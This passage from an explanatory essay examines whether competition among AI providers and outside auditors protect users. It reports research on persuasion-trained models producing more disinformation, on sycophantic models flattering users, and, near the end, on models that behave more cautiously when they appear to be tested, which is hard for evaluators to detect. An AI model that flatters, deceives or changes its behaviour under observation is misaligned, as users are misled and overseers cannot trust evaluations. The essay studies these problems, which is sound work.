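for every action and every possible set of facts. The number ε is the mix's largest error. It is zero for the two rival drug companies if each gets a weight of one half.

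The guarantee holds in every equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no provider can gain by changing its policy alone. It says that the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly aligned system, one whose provider shares her interests exactly. This version of the result assumes that such a system could tell her the best action. When both drug systems have the same sponsor, every mix of their interests still favours drug A, and ε is 6. The guarantee is then worthless, because it only keeps her payoff within 12 points of the aligned system's score of 10.

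To prove the guarantee, suppose the user is doing worse than it allows. Any provider could switch to the policy of a perfectly aligned system, and she would follow its advice whichever provider made the switch. Her payoff would rise by more than 2ε. Apart from the constant, the weighted mix of the providers' payoffs stays within ε of hers, so it would rise too. A weighted average can rise only if at least one of its parts does, so at least one provider would gain by switching, and the original situation was not an equilibrium.

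This works even if nobody knows the weights. In another version, the user tests all the systems and then uses only the best one, and the same guarantee holds with fewer assumptions.

### Which biases cancel out?

Collina and colleagues don't discuss rating agencies, so any comparison is an inference. Before 2008, the three big agencies resembled the two systems with the same sponsor because each earned its fees by satisfying the banks. A fourth agency paid by banks would have had the same bias, but Egan-Jones, which was paid by subscribers who wanted early warning of trouble, had a different one. The comparison is imperfect because a bank could decide which ratings investors saw, while the doctor can consult any system she likes.

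Some of the AI companies' biases probably cancel out. If each company's system favours that company's shopping service or office software, a user who asks several systems will hear the case for each product. But the companies may share other biases. They all gain when people use AI more, so someone who asks whether to hire a human accountant, or whether governments should regulate AI strictly, could get slanted answers from every system.

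Providers may also misjudge what users want. If each company tries to serve the user's interests and errs in its own random direction, the average of many systems will be close to what the user wants. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many systems are enough. With 10 possible actions, 10 possible sets of facts and payoffs between 0 and 1, it takes about 415 independent systems to be 95% sure that ε is no more than 0.1. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies.

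The researchers tested the condition by asking a small OpenAI model to score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's values. They reworded the instructions in 100 ways to create imperfect imitations. The best weighted mix of the imitations had about half the squared error of the best single one. In a similar test on films, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the best mix cut the error by about three quarters. A simple average did much worse than the best mix, and on films it was less accurate than the best single imitation.

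These tests are weaker evidence about real competitors than they might seem, because all 100 imitations ran on the same underlying model. In the moral test the target ran on it too, so any moral blind spot of that model would not have counted as an error. A third, more realistic test used nine language models and real people's answers to opinion polls. Again, some mix of the models matched a person better than any single model did.

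Collina and colleagues also simulated the game with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theoretical guarantee, and in most cases she gained a lot when a second provider joined.

They admit that their analysis is highly stylized. It assumes that providers find the equilibrium of a very complicated game and that the user draws the right conclusions from what the systems tell her. Under extra assumptions, they allow for a user who sometimes picks a worse option by chance, but not for one whose mistakes all go the same way, such as a user who believes whatever flatters her.

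### When every user gets the same policy

The first paper covers only one user, or many users who all want the same thing. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), covers users with different interests. It compares providers that can treat each user differently, as a chatbot with a memory can, to providers that must use a single policy for everyone. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download is in the second group.

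If AI providers can set a separate policy for each user, competition protects every user under a condition much like the original one, but if each provider has a single policy for all users, competition may protect none of them. Suppose two shops each ask two AI systems which product will sell best next month. The owner of the first system gains $1,000 if the north shop chooses well but loses $2,000 if the south shop does. The owner of the second system has the opposite interests.

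If each system must answer both shops in the same way, an honest answer costs its owner $1,000 overall. When both systems give useless answers, neither owner gains by changing policy, and the shops learn nothing. If the systems can answer each shop separately, the first will inform the north shop and the second the south shop.

The bad outcome is possible but not certain. If both systems were already honest, neither owner could gain by going silent, because the shops would use the other system. Collina and colleagues also found a stricter condition under which a single policy is safe. Each provider's interests must be a mix of the users' interests, and providers must be able to tell users everything they know. But a new user with different interests can undo existing users' protection.

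The case for personalization depends heavily on users judging advice well. A chatbot that remembers a user can explain things in a way that suits her, but it can also learn which of her mistaken beliefs she likes to have confirmed. Outsiders also find personalized answers harder to check, because only the user sees them.

### Competing for approval

Providers in these models care about what the user does, not whether she likes them. Real AI companies need people to choose their products and keep using them. This pressure should improve advice if users can recognise good advice, but otherwise it may reward AI systems for sounding good.

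El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They measured what happened as the models became more successful.

| Setting | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
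| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, although it may have started from a low level. The models wrote on behalf of the seller or the candidate, not the people reading the messages, so the results are better evidence about AI-written advertising than about assistants that users choose for themselves.

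Assistants have a related fault that researchers call sycophancy, which means they tend to agree with users and praise them whether or not the users are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had also done well in trials with a small group of users.

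Users often prefer flattery when it is less obvious. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. A company that made its chatbot franker could therefore lose customers to a competitor, much as a strict rating agency lost business from banks.

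AI users themselves reward leniency, whereas investors who relied on a mortgage rating would probably have preferred a stricter one if they had known what it would be. Having users pay instead of advertisers would not correct leniency that users like.

### When AI companies tested each other

Competing companies can also check one another by testing each other's models for safety problems. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could examine the model itself.

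Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models. It also found some sycophancy in all the models it tested from both companies, except o3. OpenAI found that in one test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept their errors low. OpenAI's models answered more questions but got more wrong.

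OpenAI and Anthropic were franker in these reports than Deloitte was in its favourable review of Andersen. Each company reported specific faults in a competitor's products and in its own. They had good reason to look for faults, since they compete for the same customers.

But either company could have refused the exchange. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its models because of a dispute over how OpenAI was using them, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. A competitor can test any model on sale, but it needs permission to remove the safeguards or to see a model before release.

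### How AI advice differs from a bond rating

Many users pay for their AI systems, so a company that gives bad advice risks losing the customers it harms. This doesn't protect everyone, because advertisers may pay for a free chatbot, and an employer or software company often chooses the system that other people use.

A second opinion from an AI system also costs much less than a second bond rating, and the user doesn't need a bank to buy it for her. She can ask two systems the same question in a minute and see both answers. In this respect AI systems are more like stock analysts than rating agencies, and analysts became less biased when more of them covered a company.

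Comparing answers helps only if the systems make different mistakes. AI companies train their systems on much of the same text and in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

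Suppose two systems each get one question in ten wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one question in 100. If they share half their mistakes, both will be wrong on five in 100. A user who treats agreement as proof could then be misled about five times as often. Similarly, the rating agencies all misjudged house prices.

How soon a user discovers a mistake depends on the question. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code works, but someone who asks how to invest a pension may wait 20 years to learn whether the advice was good. Competition should therefore do more to improve AI providers' coding than their financial advice.

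### The deadline for outside auditors

AI companies' safety auditors are closer to the auditors and rating agencies of the past, because the company they examine usually hires them. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

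On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines with the White House, whose statement appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then it must also announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, when each company will also aim to have had an independent board committee review its compliance.

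Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the AI labs' pledges are still voluntary, and that there is a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit.

An Illinois law from July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other state had required this. The law guarantees demand for auditors, which could create a regulatory licence like the one rating agencies had.

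### Who counts as independent?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its promise with a thorough examination and another with a narrow one. An evaluator might even assess controls that it had helped to design, as Andersen did with the Raptors.

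Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors. But her criticism matches what happened at Enron, and some of her remedies would make her own business harder to run. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to outside review.

Other accountants also see an opportunity. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) is EY's published advice for company directors. EY sells both audits and consulting, and one of the article's authors is a partner in its risk consulting business. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has joined with a company called AIUC to offer a standard examination of a firm's controls together with technical tests of its AI agents. Desai reports that the testers will repeat these tests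 every quarter, which suits products that change quickly.

A specialist auditor might have very few large clients. In the earlier example of DeAngelo's theory, each client was worth $1 million and being lenient carried a 5% risk of losing them all. With those figures, a firm that audited only the six companies in the accord would expect to keep $5 million if it refused to be lenient and lost a client, but $5.7 million if it gave in. A Big Four firm has far more to lose, but it could also hope to sell consulting to the same client.

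The published commitments also leave the choice of auditor to the company, unlike the system that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

### Evaluators who depend on charities

Nonprofit groups already test AI models, and many get their money from charities rather than the companies they examine. Twelve research organisations have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter with conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. One condition is that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The member groups have an interest in this, since they might do the work.

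Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the members meet their own condition. He traced links in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the groups he examines, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental group with similar links to BP and Shell.

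He applies a test from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asks its staff to list their possible conflicts of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less. This test is demanding because it covers the appearance of bias as well as actual bias, so an evaluator could fail it without ever having softened a report.

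Bak-Coleman shows that the groups are closely connected, but not that the connections have changed any findings. A charity's grant creates a different incentive from a client's fee. Many of these charities support AI safety because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their money might encourage evaluators to exaggerate dangers or neglect more ordinary harms. A funder with a large stake in an AI company could have the opposite influence. Bak-Coleman himself has strong views, calling predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims".

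Public funding would avoid both problems, although evaluators would then depend on politicians. A compulsory levy on AI companies, like the one that pays for inspections of American audit firms, would provide steadier funding, as long as the companies could not choose their inspector.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as its own risk teams and could publish what they found. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

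Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that the right to remove anything defeats the purpose. He also worries that evaluators who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks would become friends with the people they are judging. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

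Andersen's experience at Enron supports their concern, but evaluators who stay outside the company may miss important problems. Chiodo himself says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. One compromise would be to rotate the evaluators often and have someone other than the company pay them. An independent body, rather than the company, could also decide what to remove from a report to protect real secrets.

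Even a fully independent evaluator faces a problem that financial auditors don't, because an AI system, unlike a bank balance, may behave differently when it is being tested. In August, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that leading models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

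Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor would probably need both kinds of evidence, and the company would have to provide access to both real conversations and the model.
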